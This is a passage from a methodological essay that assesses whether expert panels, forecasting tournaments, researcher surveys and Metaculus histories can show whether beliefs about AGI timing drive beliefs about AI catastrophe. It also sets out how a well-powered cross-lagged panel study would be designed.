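A CLPM needs both beliefs measured at two waves and an RI-CLPM needs both at three, so LEAP can't yet support either model for any of these pairs. An analyst could test whether panelists who gave early AGI dates in Wave 8 tended to give high catastrophe forecasts in Wave 9. But without an earlier catastrophe forecast to control for, the result would only be a between-person correlation of answers given a month apart.

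Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026, appears to be the latest wave with published results as of early October. The institute mentions no repeated question in its summary of that wave. In September it was still comparing new forecasts by language models with the catastrophe forecasts from Wave 9. If it kept to its monthly schedule, it has probably run more surveys since July, and some may repeat earlier questions.

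Murphy and colleagues say they will revisit questions from earlier waves "beginning in year two", which started in the summer of 2026, to see how views change in aggregate and within individuals. If the institute repeated the AGI and catastrophe questions at nine-month intervals, and analysts treated Waves 8 and 9 as a single starting point, the panel would have three waves of data on both beliefs by the end of 2027, within the three years the institute has promised. But the institute hasn't said which questions it will repeat, or whether it will ask about timing and catastrophe in the same survey.

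Outside researchers would also need the panelists' individual answers. The institute publishes medians, averages and shares, and its summaries of Waves 8, 9 and 10 don't provide individual answers. Releasing them could be awkward because many panelists are prominent, and a file listing each expert's profession, employer and forecasts might identify some of them even without names.

The institute could avoid this by publishing only the variances and covariances of the answers. For two beliefs measured in three waves, an analyst could fit the basic RI-CLPM to 21 variances and covariances, calculated from people who answered every time. These wouldn't be enough to study attrition or when each person answered, but the institute could run those checks itself.

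## What can forecasting tournaments and surveys of AI researchers support?

Researchers have collected forecasts about AI from tournaments and surveys since 2016, so an analyst might not have to wait for the expert panel to build up three waves. To fit an RI-CLPM to beliefs about timing and catastrophe, she would need a source that passes five tests:

- The same people answer every time.
- The wording stays the same, so that a new answer means a new belief.
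- There are at least three waves.
- People answer questions about both timing and catastrophe.
- Researchers can get the individual answers, or at least the variances and covariances calculated from them.

None of the sources below passes all five. Some come close, and others can answer a narrower question, such as whether people *say* they infer danger from short timelines.

### A tournament in four stages

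The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to a panel survey in its design. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Of these, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally once more after reading another team's arguments. They could revise at each stage, so the institute has up to four answers per person to the same questions, including some about the arrival of advanced AI and catastrophes it might cause.

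But few participants answered the questions on timing. The table gives the median forecasts, with the number of people who answered in brackets. These counts are ranges because some people skipped some dates.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) | 46% (5) |
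| Year of advanced AI | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |

At most 47 people (32 + 15) forecast Bostrom's verdict for any one year. An RI-CLPM with four waves has 27 parameters, so there would be fewer than two people per parameter. Holding the lagged effects constant across waves would reduce the parameters to 19, which is still too many for a group this small.

The forecasts also moved very little, and the institute reported that few people changed their minds even though it rewarded participants for persuading others. When forecasting closed, superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. With so few changes of mind, an RI-CLPM would have little within-person change to analyze, however many stages the tournament had.

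The larger changes that appear in a survey after the tournament may come mostly from a difference in who answered. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants again how likely it was that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, and the AI specialists' median fell from 25% to 5%. This is odd because OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, which we might have expected to raise the forecasts. But only 10 of these experts had answered the question during the tournament, while 58 answered afterwards. Even if those 10 never changed their minds, the median could have fallen because the other 48 had always thought such growth less likely.

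The survey also suggests that wording matters. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later took the survey gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. The new question defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy just as much. Bostrom could affirm AGI long before AI met that definition. The group that answered also grew from about 30 to 78, so we can't say how much of the gap came from the wording.

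### Why team discussion makes a poor test

Even if we had every answer from hundreds of tournament participants, discussion between stages would make it hard to see how beliefs affect one another outside a tournament.

Teammates hear the same arguments about several questions. A persuasive member might argue in July that AI will soon match human abilities, and in August that nobody could control it. Teammates who find him convincing would forecast earlier dates at one stage and a higher probability of catastrophe at the next, while the rest of the team would ignore him. The RI-CLPM would then give a positive γ, even if none of his teammates had inferred danger from timing. News that moves two beliefs at different speeds causes the same problem, but here the organisers created the news by putting people into teams.

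Teammates' beliefs also change together, so 48 people provide less information than 48 independent observations would. If there were eight teams of six, and team membership explained 30% of the variation in how much people's beliefs changed, the effective sample size for estimating the average change would be 48 / (1 + 5 × 0.3), or about 19.

Four months is also a short time for beliefs like these to change. The stages were weeks apart, and participants stopped updating on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. So most of the movement between stages probably came from talking to teammates, and little from watching AI develop. The teams also drew on the other sources in this section. One team pointed out that the forecast date for AGI on the website Metaculus had recently moved 15 years closer, cited the AI Impacts survey, and suggested deferring somewhat to people who had thought hard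 about the question.

The teams' written summaries are more useful for our question than the numbers. Hadshar quotes several. One team wrote that people who gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe pointed to the rapid development of AI. Another argued for a lower probability because a catastrophe on that scale would probably require AGI, and many experts doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. So some participants presented timing as a reason for their view of the danger. They may have settled on a number first and looked for reasons later, but their explanations are still more direct evidence than a correlation that people infer one belief from another.

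Experts in a Delphi study also answer in rounds, and they usually see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 AI experts, held in late 2025. That is far more people than answered the tournament's timing questions. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But "catastrophic" could mean a loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without threatening human survival. The experts rated risks, vulnerability and responsibility, and gave no date for human-level AI. The feedback between rounds would also pull people towards the group on every question.

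### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

After the tournament, the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It held an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposing views work together on the question that divides them. In 2023, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at the start and at the end:

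| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

In percentage points, the gap between the groups shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved. In log-odds, the gap shrank by only 8%, with the sceptics moving up by 0.18 and the worried group moving down by 0.29. Whether the worried group did almost all of the updating therefore depends on the scale, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either scale when one group is at 0.1% and the other at 25%.

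A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought the result was mostly a selection effect. If you pick the most sceptical superforecasters and the most worried experts, it is no surprise that they still hold the most extreme views eight weeks later. I think selection does mostly explain the size of the gap. But picking people for their extreme answers should also produce some convergence through regression to the mean, so the small convergence isn't good evidence of persuasion.

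Medians of 11 people also reveal very little about individuals. The median is the sixth-highest answer, and the other ten people could have changed their minds a lot without moving it. Even with the individual answers, 22 people would be too few to tell whether changes in their dates were related to changes in their risk estimates. If the two were unrelated, the correlation in a sample this size could easily fall between −0.42 and +0.42.

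One of the sceptics commented that the sceptics considered even a risk of 0.1% to 1% frighteningly high, and that the two groups were surprisingly close on the risk over the next 1,000 years. If that's accurate, some of the disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 was about when it might happen. A question with a deadline mixes beliefs about timing with beliefs about danger. Someone can sharply lower her probability of catastrophe by 2100 because she now expects advanced AI in 2110, without becoming any less afraid of it. In a panel that asked only about 2100, it would look as if the later date had persuaded her that AI was safer.

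### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds. Portfolio gives the year in which respondents expected even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
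| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast horizon shrank by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from the forecast date moving earlier, mostly between 2022 and 2023. The surveys don't cover these researchers' views on the events of 2025 and 2026, because the newest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

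The rounds total 5,448 responses, but AI Impacts drew a fresh sample each time. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. We can't tell from the averages how much of the shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from newcomers who expect AI sooner.

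Each researcher also answered only some of the questions. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post, reports that some participants forecast high-level machine intelligence while others forecast the full automation of labour. In the latest round, the 50% date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The 56-year gap between these similar-sounding questions is about three times as large as the shift in the main forecast over eight years. If someone answered one question in 2023 and the other in 2024, the difference between her answers would be almost no evidence of how her beliefs had changed.

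Splitting the questionnaire lets AI Impacts ask more questions without tiring people, and random assignment keeps the averages comparable, but the split leaves gaps in each person's answers that matter for a study of individuals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who finished the survey answered questions about extinction or similar outcomes in two different ways. Within a round, an analyst could therefore compare when people expect high-level machine intelligence with how much they fear these outcomes, for everyone who also answered the question about timing.

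It is easy to overstate the rise in fear between the last two rounds, when the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome doubled from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. Because people tend to give round numbers, the median might well have been 5% again if only 49% had answered 10% or more. In 2023, one of the four versions of the question already had a median of 10%. If a few percent of researchers changed their answers, or a few additional worried researchers chose to reply, that could account for much of the apparent doubling.

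### Could anyone match the respondents?

Some researchers must have answered more than one round, since people who publish at NeurIPS one year often publish there the next. But AI Impacts anonymised the 2023 answers before releasing them, so outsiders can't match them to other years. AI Impacts might be able to, if it recorded which email address each answer came from. Zhang and colleagues later used such a record from the 2016 survey.

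A rough calculation suggests that the matched group would be small. If AI Impacts invited half of the 2,778 respondents from 2023 again and 10% of those invited replied, about 139 people would have taken part twice. If each person had an even chance in each round of getting the question about high-level machine intelligence, only about 35 would have answered it both times. Researchers have also asked this question in two forms, either giving years and asking for probabilities or giving probabilities and asking for years. If respondents were split evenly between the two forms in each round, about 17 would have answered the same form both times.

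These shares are guesses. People who reply once are probably more likely to reply again, so the true number might be several times larger, but even then almost nobody would have answered in three rounds.

When a survey doesn't follow the same people over time, economists sometimes follow groups instead. An analyst could calculate the average forecast date and average risk estimate in each round for people who finished their first degree in 2005–2010, in 2011–2015 and so on, and treat each group as if it were one person. But groups would differ less than individuals do, and all of them would have lived through the same news. Group membership would also change, because researchers enter the sample only when they publish. With four rounds and a handful of groups, an analyst could use this method to form hypotheses but hardly to test them.

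### The people who answered in 2016 and 2019

Zhang and colleagues followed individuals over time, and believed theirs was the first survey on AI progress to do so. As a group, their 49 matched respondents moved their forecast date from 2062 to 2076.

The shift depends on how the question was framed. Forecasts changed significantly among people who were given fixed dates and asked for probabilities (p = 0.03), but showed almost no sign of change among people who were given probabilities and asked for dates (p = 0.86). A real change of opinion over the same three years should have appeared in both groups, although about 25 people in each would be too few to rule out chance.

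The group that gave probabilities also forecast slightly different events in the two surveys, because the question was about the next 10, 20 and 40 years. "In 20 years" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2039 in the second, so someone whose views hadn't changed should have given a slightly higher probability in 2019.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues changed many of the 2016 questions. But for returning respondents, they kept the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence and the 2016 question on its long-run effects, in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

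Some of the returning respondents probably answered the questions on both timing and extinction in both years. If so, Zhang and colleagues have the earliest data I know of in which the same people forecast both more than once. But they combined everyone's answers on long-run effects, so we can't see how the returning respondents' views changed. With two waves, an analyst could at most check whether people who changed their forecast dates also changed their view of the outcome.

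Zhang and colleagues tested, among 289 newly contacted researchers, whether AI timelines were related to how well people expected AI to turn out. They scored each person's expected outcome from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). A one-point higher score was associated with a timeline about 3% shorter, but the uncertainty ranged from 24% shorter to 24% longer. They therefore found no sign that researchers who expected AI sooner expected it to go worse.

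This counts against the idea that a shared disposition has always tied the two beliefs together. If the association was absent among researchers in 2019 and is strong among AI safety researchers now, then either the groups differ or the link formed later, perhaps as researchers heard more arguments connecting timing to danger. The evidence is weak, though, because the outcome score combines hopes and fears, so someone who expects either paradise or extinction scores about the same as someone who expects little to happen.

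Repeated cross-sections could help here. If the correlation between when researchers expect advanced AI and how much they fear it had grown steadily across the AI Impacts rounds, the growth would be hard to explain by a fixed trait alone. An analyst would need individual answers from every round and would have to check that a change in who replied didn't cause the growth.

### Forecast histories on Metaculus

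Metaculus users can forecast when AI will reach a specified level and revise their forecasts whenever they like. The site also has questions about global catastrophes caused by AI. In principle, its records hold years of forecasts by the same people on both subjects, with each question's wording fixed while it is open.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on the site's questions about general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five. But the public graph shows a combined forecast that gives more weight to recent entries, and it can move either because existing users revise their forecasts or because new users arrive with different ones. Surveys that draw a fresh sample each time have the same weakness. An analyst would need the history of each account to separate the two effects.

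Even with those histories, she would have to decide what counts as a wave. She could record everyone's latest forecast on the last day of each quarter, but many of those forecasts would be stale. Someone who forecast once in 2022 and never came back would appear to have held the same belief for four years, and people like that would inflate the RI-CLPM's estimates of how stable beliefs are.

Stale forecasts can also make beliefs that changed together appear to have changed in sequence. Suppose Olga reads in March that an AI system has broken into a company's computers, and she immediately expects human-level AI sooner and thinks catastrophe more likely. She updates her forecast on the timing question that evening but doesn't open the catastrophe question until September, so her record shows a shorter timeline in March and greater worry six months later. If users generally check the timing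 questions more often, which seems plausible because those questions are more popular, estimates of γ from forecast histories across the whole site would be above zero.

Continuous-time cross-lagged models can handle unequal gaps between answers, which would solve the problem of choosing waves. But they would still treat the date of Olga's answer as the date of her belief. An analyst could reduce this error by keeping only the occasions when someone updated their answers to both questions on the same day, but that would leave a small group of unusually devoted users, mostly answering on days with dramatic news.

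### Yearly surveys of people who follow AI closely

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, runs a yearly survey in which people forecast the next year's developments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the 2025 results with the AI Digest and others. Most of the 421 participants came through the AI Digest's X posts and newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

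The survey measured both beliefs in a larger group than the tournament did. The organisers ranked forecasters by name, so they could also match at least some people from year to year. A 2026 survey followed. If enough people return in 2027 and the organisers keep both questions, there will be three waves.

However, the participants are so alike that the correlation between timelines and fear will be weaker among them than among AI researchers in general. If the correlation is 0.5 across all AI researchers, and the participants' timelines are half as spread out, the correlation among participants would be only about 0.28. The sample also provides little evidence about sceptics, and some explanations of the link between the two beliefs may apply only to people who already think AI is dangerous.

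This is the only one of the surveys in which participants forecast things that would be settled within a year, so we can calculate how surprised each person should have been. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%.

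Some participants' forecasts were much closer than others'. An analyst could test whether the people whose forecasts fell furthest short changed their predicted dates for advanced AI the most, and whether they also became more worried. Forecast error would measure news better than whether someone had read an article, because it records how far the news departed from what that person expected. It wouldn't fully solve the problem of news that changes both beliefs, since a high score on a hacking benchmark could reasonably make people expect AI sooner and fear it more. A surprise about revenue would be easier to interpret, because it is evidence about the pace of AI but less about its dangers.

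Epoch AI also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores, though they were no more accurate than the rest. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still give a late date for high-level machine intelligence because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work. An analyst who used benchmark forecasts as a substitute for timelines would miss these people.

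### Forecasters who publish their revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publish updates to their forecasts, including AGI dates going back to 2021. They explain what changed their minds at greater length than almost any survey respondent. For example, they have compared their scenario with what happened and estimated that AI is developing at roughly 70–90% of the pace it described.

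Their revisions would still be a poor basis for a cross-lagged model. The milestone they forecast changed from a "superhuman coder" to a slightly easier "automated coder". They also used to extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but now put the most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers. A date that moves after such changes may reflect a better model rather than a new belief about AI. They aim to publish every quarter but sometimes fall behind. They also influence each other. In one update, Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher.

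They also noticed in 2026 that they hadn't agreed on what they were forecasting. Their documents implied that they had allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that this wouldn't happen. They now forecast when AI would arrive if it develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but it hides one of the effects that a panel should test for, in which fear makes people expect governments to step in and so give later dates.

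The updates give dates but don't regularly include a probability of catastrophe. Even if they did, an analyst would need about 29 pairs of changes from one forecaster to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between changes in one belief and later changes in the other. At one update a quarter, that takes more than seven years. The result would describe only that forecaster, and people who publish detailed arguments about AI risk are probably much more likely than others to connect the two beliefs deliberately.

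### How the sources compare

The tournament passes more of the tests than any other source with existing data, but few people answered its questions on timing, and discussion among participants contaminates the changes in their forecasts. Metaculus might be the best place to look next, if the site shared account histories and an analyst found a way to deal with stale forecasts. The yearly AI Digest survey could become a better source than either by 2027, though only for people who already expect advanced AI soon.

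| Source | Same people? | Same wording? | Three waves? | Both beliefs? | Individual answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Yes, but at most 58 on any timing question | Yes | Yes, four stages in about four months | Yes | The institute holds them |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Yes, 22 people | Yes | No, medians from before and after | Medians here cover catastrophe only | The institute holds them |
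| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016–2024 | No, fresh samples | Almost | Yes, four rounds | Yes, but not for every respondent | Public for 2023, without names |
| 2016 respondents contacted again in 2019 | Yes, 49 people | Yes for the main questions, but the deadlines moved | No, two | Probably, for some people | The researchers hold them |
| Delphi study of AI risks, 2025 | Yes, up to 272 people | Probably | Yes, three rounds close together | No, risks only | The researchers hold them |
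| Metaculus forecast histories | Some users return | Yes, within each question | Yes, at irregular times | Yes, in separate questions | The site holds them |
| AI Digest yearly surveys | Some people may return | Not yet clear | Not yet, two | Yes in 2025 | The organisers hold them |
| Kokotajlo's and Lifland's published revisions | Yes, but very few people | No, milestones and assumptions changed | Yes, at irregular times | Mostly timing | Yes |
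| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025 | Yes | Yes, for the one question repeated so far | Not yet for either belief | Yes, but in different waves | The institute publishes summaries |

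## What would a panel need in order to answer the question?

A panel designed to answer this question could close most of these gaps. It would ask about timing, control and catastrophe in the same words at least four or five times, and it would need far more people than any existing panel of AI experts. Its designers would also have to check that answering the questions doesn't change people's views, and that the questions still mean the same thing to them as AI improves.

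### What to ask

A panel would need several questions about each belief, because noise in single answers can make one belief seem to drive another. In the earlier example with noisy catastrophe answers, averaging three equally noisy questions would only reduce the false γ from 0.38 to 0.27. Treating the answers as separate measures of one belief, as Mulder and Hamaker's extension of the model does, removes the false effect if the noise in each question is independent.

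A questionnaire might look like this:

| Belief | Questions at every wave |
|---|---|
| Timing | Chance that AI matches skilled professionals at nearly all desk work by the end of 2035; the same by the end of 2045; agreement that such AI is decades away |
| Control | Chance that developers permanently lose the ability to shut down an AI system within 20 years of that point; chance that governments could enforce a worldwide halt; agreement that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly |
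| Catastrophe | Chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within 20 years of that point; the same by 2100; agreement that people exaggerate the risk of an AI disaster |

The catastrophe question covers the 20 years after advanced AI arrives, because a 2100 deadline would mix beliefs about when it will arrive with beliefs about how dangerous it is. The timing questions use fixed dates so that respondents forecast the same event at every wave.

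The survey should ask about general pessimism and distrust of technology companies once, at the start. At every wave it should ask which AI news people noticed and how much it changed their minds. It should also ask how likely catastrophe would be if advanced AI arrived early and if it arrived late, much as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) did for rapid and slow progress.

Three beliefs give six cross-lagged effects. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore name the two effects between timing and catastrophe as their main tests before seeing any data.

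### How many people

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to pass that test, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error of a standardised effect is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so one lag needs about (2.8 / effect)² people.

*Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects* (Orth, Meier et al., 2022) collected 1,330 estimates from psychology journals to judge which effects are realistic. It suggests calling an effect of 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large. These are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the CLPM, and the RI-CLPM percentiles were slightly lower (0.02, 0.05 and 0.11).

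By the rough rule, a panel needs 1,600 people to detect an effect of 0.07. With the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8 of LEAP, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.17, and 90% of the published RI-CLPM effects were no larger than that.

Even the benchmarks may be too high. Orth and colleagues ignored the sign of each effect, so chance errors in either direction count as effects. In samples of about 494 people, their median size, half of all estimates would be larger than 0.03 in absolute value even if every true effect were zero.

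The rough rule also treats people's usual levels as known, whereas the RI-CLPM has to estimate how much they vary. Mulder (2024), in *Structural Equation Modeling for Description, Prediction, and Causation*, simulated what this costs. The table shows how many people the RI-CLPM needed for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10, for which the rough rule gives 784:

| Share of variance that is stable between people | Four waves | Five waves |
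|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 70% | More than 2,000 | 1,600 or more |

Three waves are enough to fit the model, but they weren't enough to find a small effect in any of these cases, even with 2,000 people.

AI beliefs may be closer to the bottom row than the top, since Finnish adults' attitudes to AI varied much more between people than within them. Mulder calls the figures lower bounds because the simulated data were complete, free of measurement error and normally distributed. But real estimates of the chance of catastrophe cluster near zero, with a few very high answers.

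The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so we can scale the five-wave figure of 1,400 people to other effect sizes. An effect of 0.07 would take about 2,900 people and an effect of 0.12 about 970. With 264 people and five waves, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.23.

Analysts can reduce these sample sizes by assuming that the lagged effects are the same between every pair of neighbouring waves. Five waves then give four estimates of the same effect. Four independent estimates would cut the number of people needed to a quarter, but these all depend on the same estimated intercepts, so planners should simulate the saving with Mulder's powRICLPM package. If the four estimates were as informative as two independent ones, 1,400 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.07.

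It would be hard to find 1,400 AI experts who will keep answering. If 7% of those invited joined, as in LEAP, and about two-thirds of them stayed to the end, researchers would have to invite about 30,000 people. AI Impacts emailed fewer than 20,000 for its latest survey. Paying 1,400 experts $167 per survey, the rate Murphy and colleagues offer, would cost almost $1.2 million over five waves.

LEAP already has 1,400 members of the public, who receive $8 per survey, so paying them for five waves would cost $56,000. A well-powered study of the public therefore seems feasible much sooner than one of experts. Researchers would have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. The results also might not apply to experts, whose views are probably more settled.

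### How far apart to put the waves

If a change in someone's timeline keeps affecting their worry, the effect builds up over time and then fades as both beliefs return to their usual levels. Dormann and Griffin (2015), in *Optimal Time Lags in Panel Studies*, calculate when it is largest. If α and δ are the shares of a departure in timeline and catastrophe beliefs that carry over from one month to the next, and only timelines affect catastrophe beliefs, the best gap in months is:

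t = ln(ln α / ln δ) / (ln δ − ln α)

If the same share δ of each belief carries over from one month to the next, the best gap between survey waves is −1 / ln δ months. In an example with monthly shares of 0.83 and 0.82, the best gap is 5.2 months. The best gap doesn't depend on how strongly one belief affects the other unless the effect runs both ways, in which case the best gap is longer.

Suppose 90% of a departure in timelines and 80% of a departure in catastrophe beliefs carry over each month, and the monthly cross-lagged effect is 0.05. The best gap is 6.4 months. The last column uses the rough rule, so the RI-CLPM would need more people:

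| Gap between waves | Effect of timelines on catastrophe beliefs | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 | 3,100 |
| 3 months | 0.11 | 670 |
| 6 months | 0.13 | 430 |
| 12 months | 0.11 | 690 |
| 24 months | 0.04 | 5,600 |

Nobody yet knows the shares for AI risk beliefs. Dormann and Griffin recommend a short pilot with closely spaced waves to estimate these shares, because researchers who start with waves too far apart can't add the missing ones later. For example, 300 people could answer the survey every month for five months.

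The pilot should estimate how much of a departure from a person's usual level carries over from one month to the next. Plain month-to-month correlations between answers would mislead the planners, because a person's stable outlook keeps those correlations high. If they were 0.95 for both beliefs, the formula would give a gap of about 19 months. If only 80% of a departure carried over each month, the right gap would be about 4.5 months.

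Waves should also be equally spaced, so that the analyst can assume lagged effects are the same from one wave to the next. But people can make inferences within minutes, and no schedule of waves will separate those inferences from the effects of news, so the study also needs to randomly assign information to respondents.

### Whether the survey changes people's beliefs

Answering a survey can change a person's later answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who has never put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe may start reading about it after being asked. Answering questions on timing and danger together may also lead her to notice that her views on them don't fit together and adjust one, in which case the survey has caused the inference that researchers meant to observe.

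Researchers can test for this by randomly choosing some recruits to start late. If 1,200 people started at wave 1 and 300 at wave 3, the two groups should give similar answers at wave 3. With these group sizes, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in the average answer, or a difference between correlations of 0.40 among newcomers and 0.54 among the others. Some of the 1,200 will have dropped out by wave 3, so the analyst should first weight the rest to match the original recruits on profession and other background characteristics.

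The survey could also ask a random quarter of the panel about timing and catastrophe on different days. If the two beliefs were more strongly correlated among people who answered both on the same day, the questionnaire itself would be producing part of the correlation. Researchers should keep the group's forecasts private until the panel ends, so that panelists don't shift their answers towards the group's.

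### Whether the questions keep their meaning

An answer can also change because respondents have come to interpret the question differently. A question has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying belief in the same way at every wave.

In LEAP's AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with professionals "based on 2025 performance" so that the bar won't rise as professionals learn to work with better AI tools. Other parts of the definition can still shift. AI must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, so if AI pushed wages down, it would have to become cheaper to qualify. Panelists may also become stricter about what they call AGI as they get used to capable systems.

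If everyone's standard rose equally, the wave averages would account for the change. But if only daily AI users became stricter, their dates would move later even though they still expected the same progress. The RI-CLPM would treat that as a change in their beliefs about timing. Orth and colleagues note that such shifts can make a belief look less stable than it is, which can distort the cross-lagged effects.

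With several questions per belief, an analyst can test whether the questions measure it the same way at every wave. If a model that holds each question's loading (the strength of its relation to the belief) constant across waves fits almost as well as one that lets it vary, she can interpret the lagged effects. To compare average beliefs over time, she also has to test whether people with the same underlying belief give the same average answer to each question at every wave. If answers to the AGI date question moved three years later while answers to the other timing questions stayed the same, the model would fail this last test, and she would know which question to examine.

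This test can miss a shift that affects all the questions in the same way, so researchers could also describe an imaginary AI system in the same words at every wave and ask whether it would count as human-level. For example, the system might do any office job as well as a top professional but make one serious mistake a week. If 60% said yes in the first wave and 40% in the fourth, people's standards for "human-level" would have risen.

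### People who leave

Structural equation software keeps people who miss waves in the analysis, but it can't correct for people who drop out because of a change the survey didn't record, such as becoming too frightened to want to think about AI.

To reduce this problem, researchers should keep inviting people who skip a wave and offer them a two-minute version with one question per belief. They should also compare the earlier answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed, and add whatever predicts dropping out to the model.

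They can then calculate how different the leavers would have to be to overturn the result. Assuming the two groups are otherwise similar, if 70% of the panel stayed and γ among them was 0.10, γ for the whole panel would be zero only if it was about −0.23 among the leavers. An effect that large in the opposite direction seems unlikely.

### Sudden events and assigned information

If something important happens while a survey is open, as when METR published its Mythos result during LEAP's Wave 8, researchers can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike, and they usually aren't, because conscientious people tend to answer early. Researchers can fix this by inviting people on randomly chosen days.

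The event should also directly affect only one of the beliefs. Suppose a benchmark result raises the average probability people give to advanced AI by 2035 from 40% to 46%, and the probability they give to catastrophe rises from 8% to 8.9%. If the result affected beliefs about catastrophe only by changing timelines, each percentage point added to the probability of advanced AI by 2035 raised the probability of catastrophe by 0.15 points. That assumption is plausible for a result about the length of coding tasks, but not for a break-in by AI agents, which is frightening in itself.

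If an event happens near the end of a survey, there are also few later responses to compare with the earlier ones. If 26 of 264 people answered after the event, researchers could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.58 standard deviations or more. With 700 people before and 700 after, they could detect shifts as small as 0.15 standard deviations.

Instead of waiting for events, researchers could run an experiment a few weeks after the last wave. They could show a random half of the panel evidence about the speed of AI progress, such as sales of AI chips, and show the other half a passage on an unrelated subject. This would help to separate inference from news, because the evidence would be assigned at random. Researchers should pick evidence that has little bearing on danger, and ask readers whether it also changed their view of how controllable AI is.

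The effect on catastrophe beliefs would probably be small. If the passage moved timelines by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation in timelines moved catastrophe beliefs by 0.3, the catastrophe answers would move by 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 1,900 people per group if they had not been surveyed before. If the analyst could adjust for earlier answers that correlate at 0.8 with the new ones, 700 per group would be enough, so the 1,400 people who finished the panel would make a good sample. Testing whether fear changes timelines would take another 700 panel members, who would read about danger instead.

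### A plan to publish in advance

Researchers should publish their criteria before they look at the answers, because a panel this complex will produce something that fits almost any explanation. This plan assumes 1,400 people who complete five equally spaced waves, followed by the experiment:

| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shared disposition | People's usual levels on timing and catastrophe correlate. γ, β and the same-wave correlation between residuals are all close to zero. Evidence about speed changes timelines but not fear, and forecasts of catastrophe barely differ between early and late arrival. Distrust or pessimism, measured at the start, explains part of the correlation between usual levels. |
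| People infer danger from short timelines | Evidence about speed changes both timelines and fear, and people give higher forecasts of catastrophe if AI arrives early. In the panel, γ is at least 0.07 after adjusting for reactions to news, or the residuals correlate within waves. |
| People infer short timelines from danger | Evidence about danger changes both fear and timelines. In the panel, β is at least 0.07 in size after adjusting for reactions to news, or the residuals correlate within waves. |
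| Neither | The two beliefs change together during the panel, but evidence about one doesn't change the other, and reactions to news account for most of the link. Usual levels are unrelated. |
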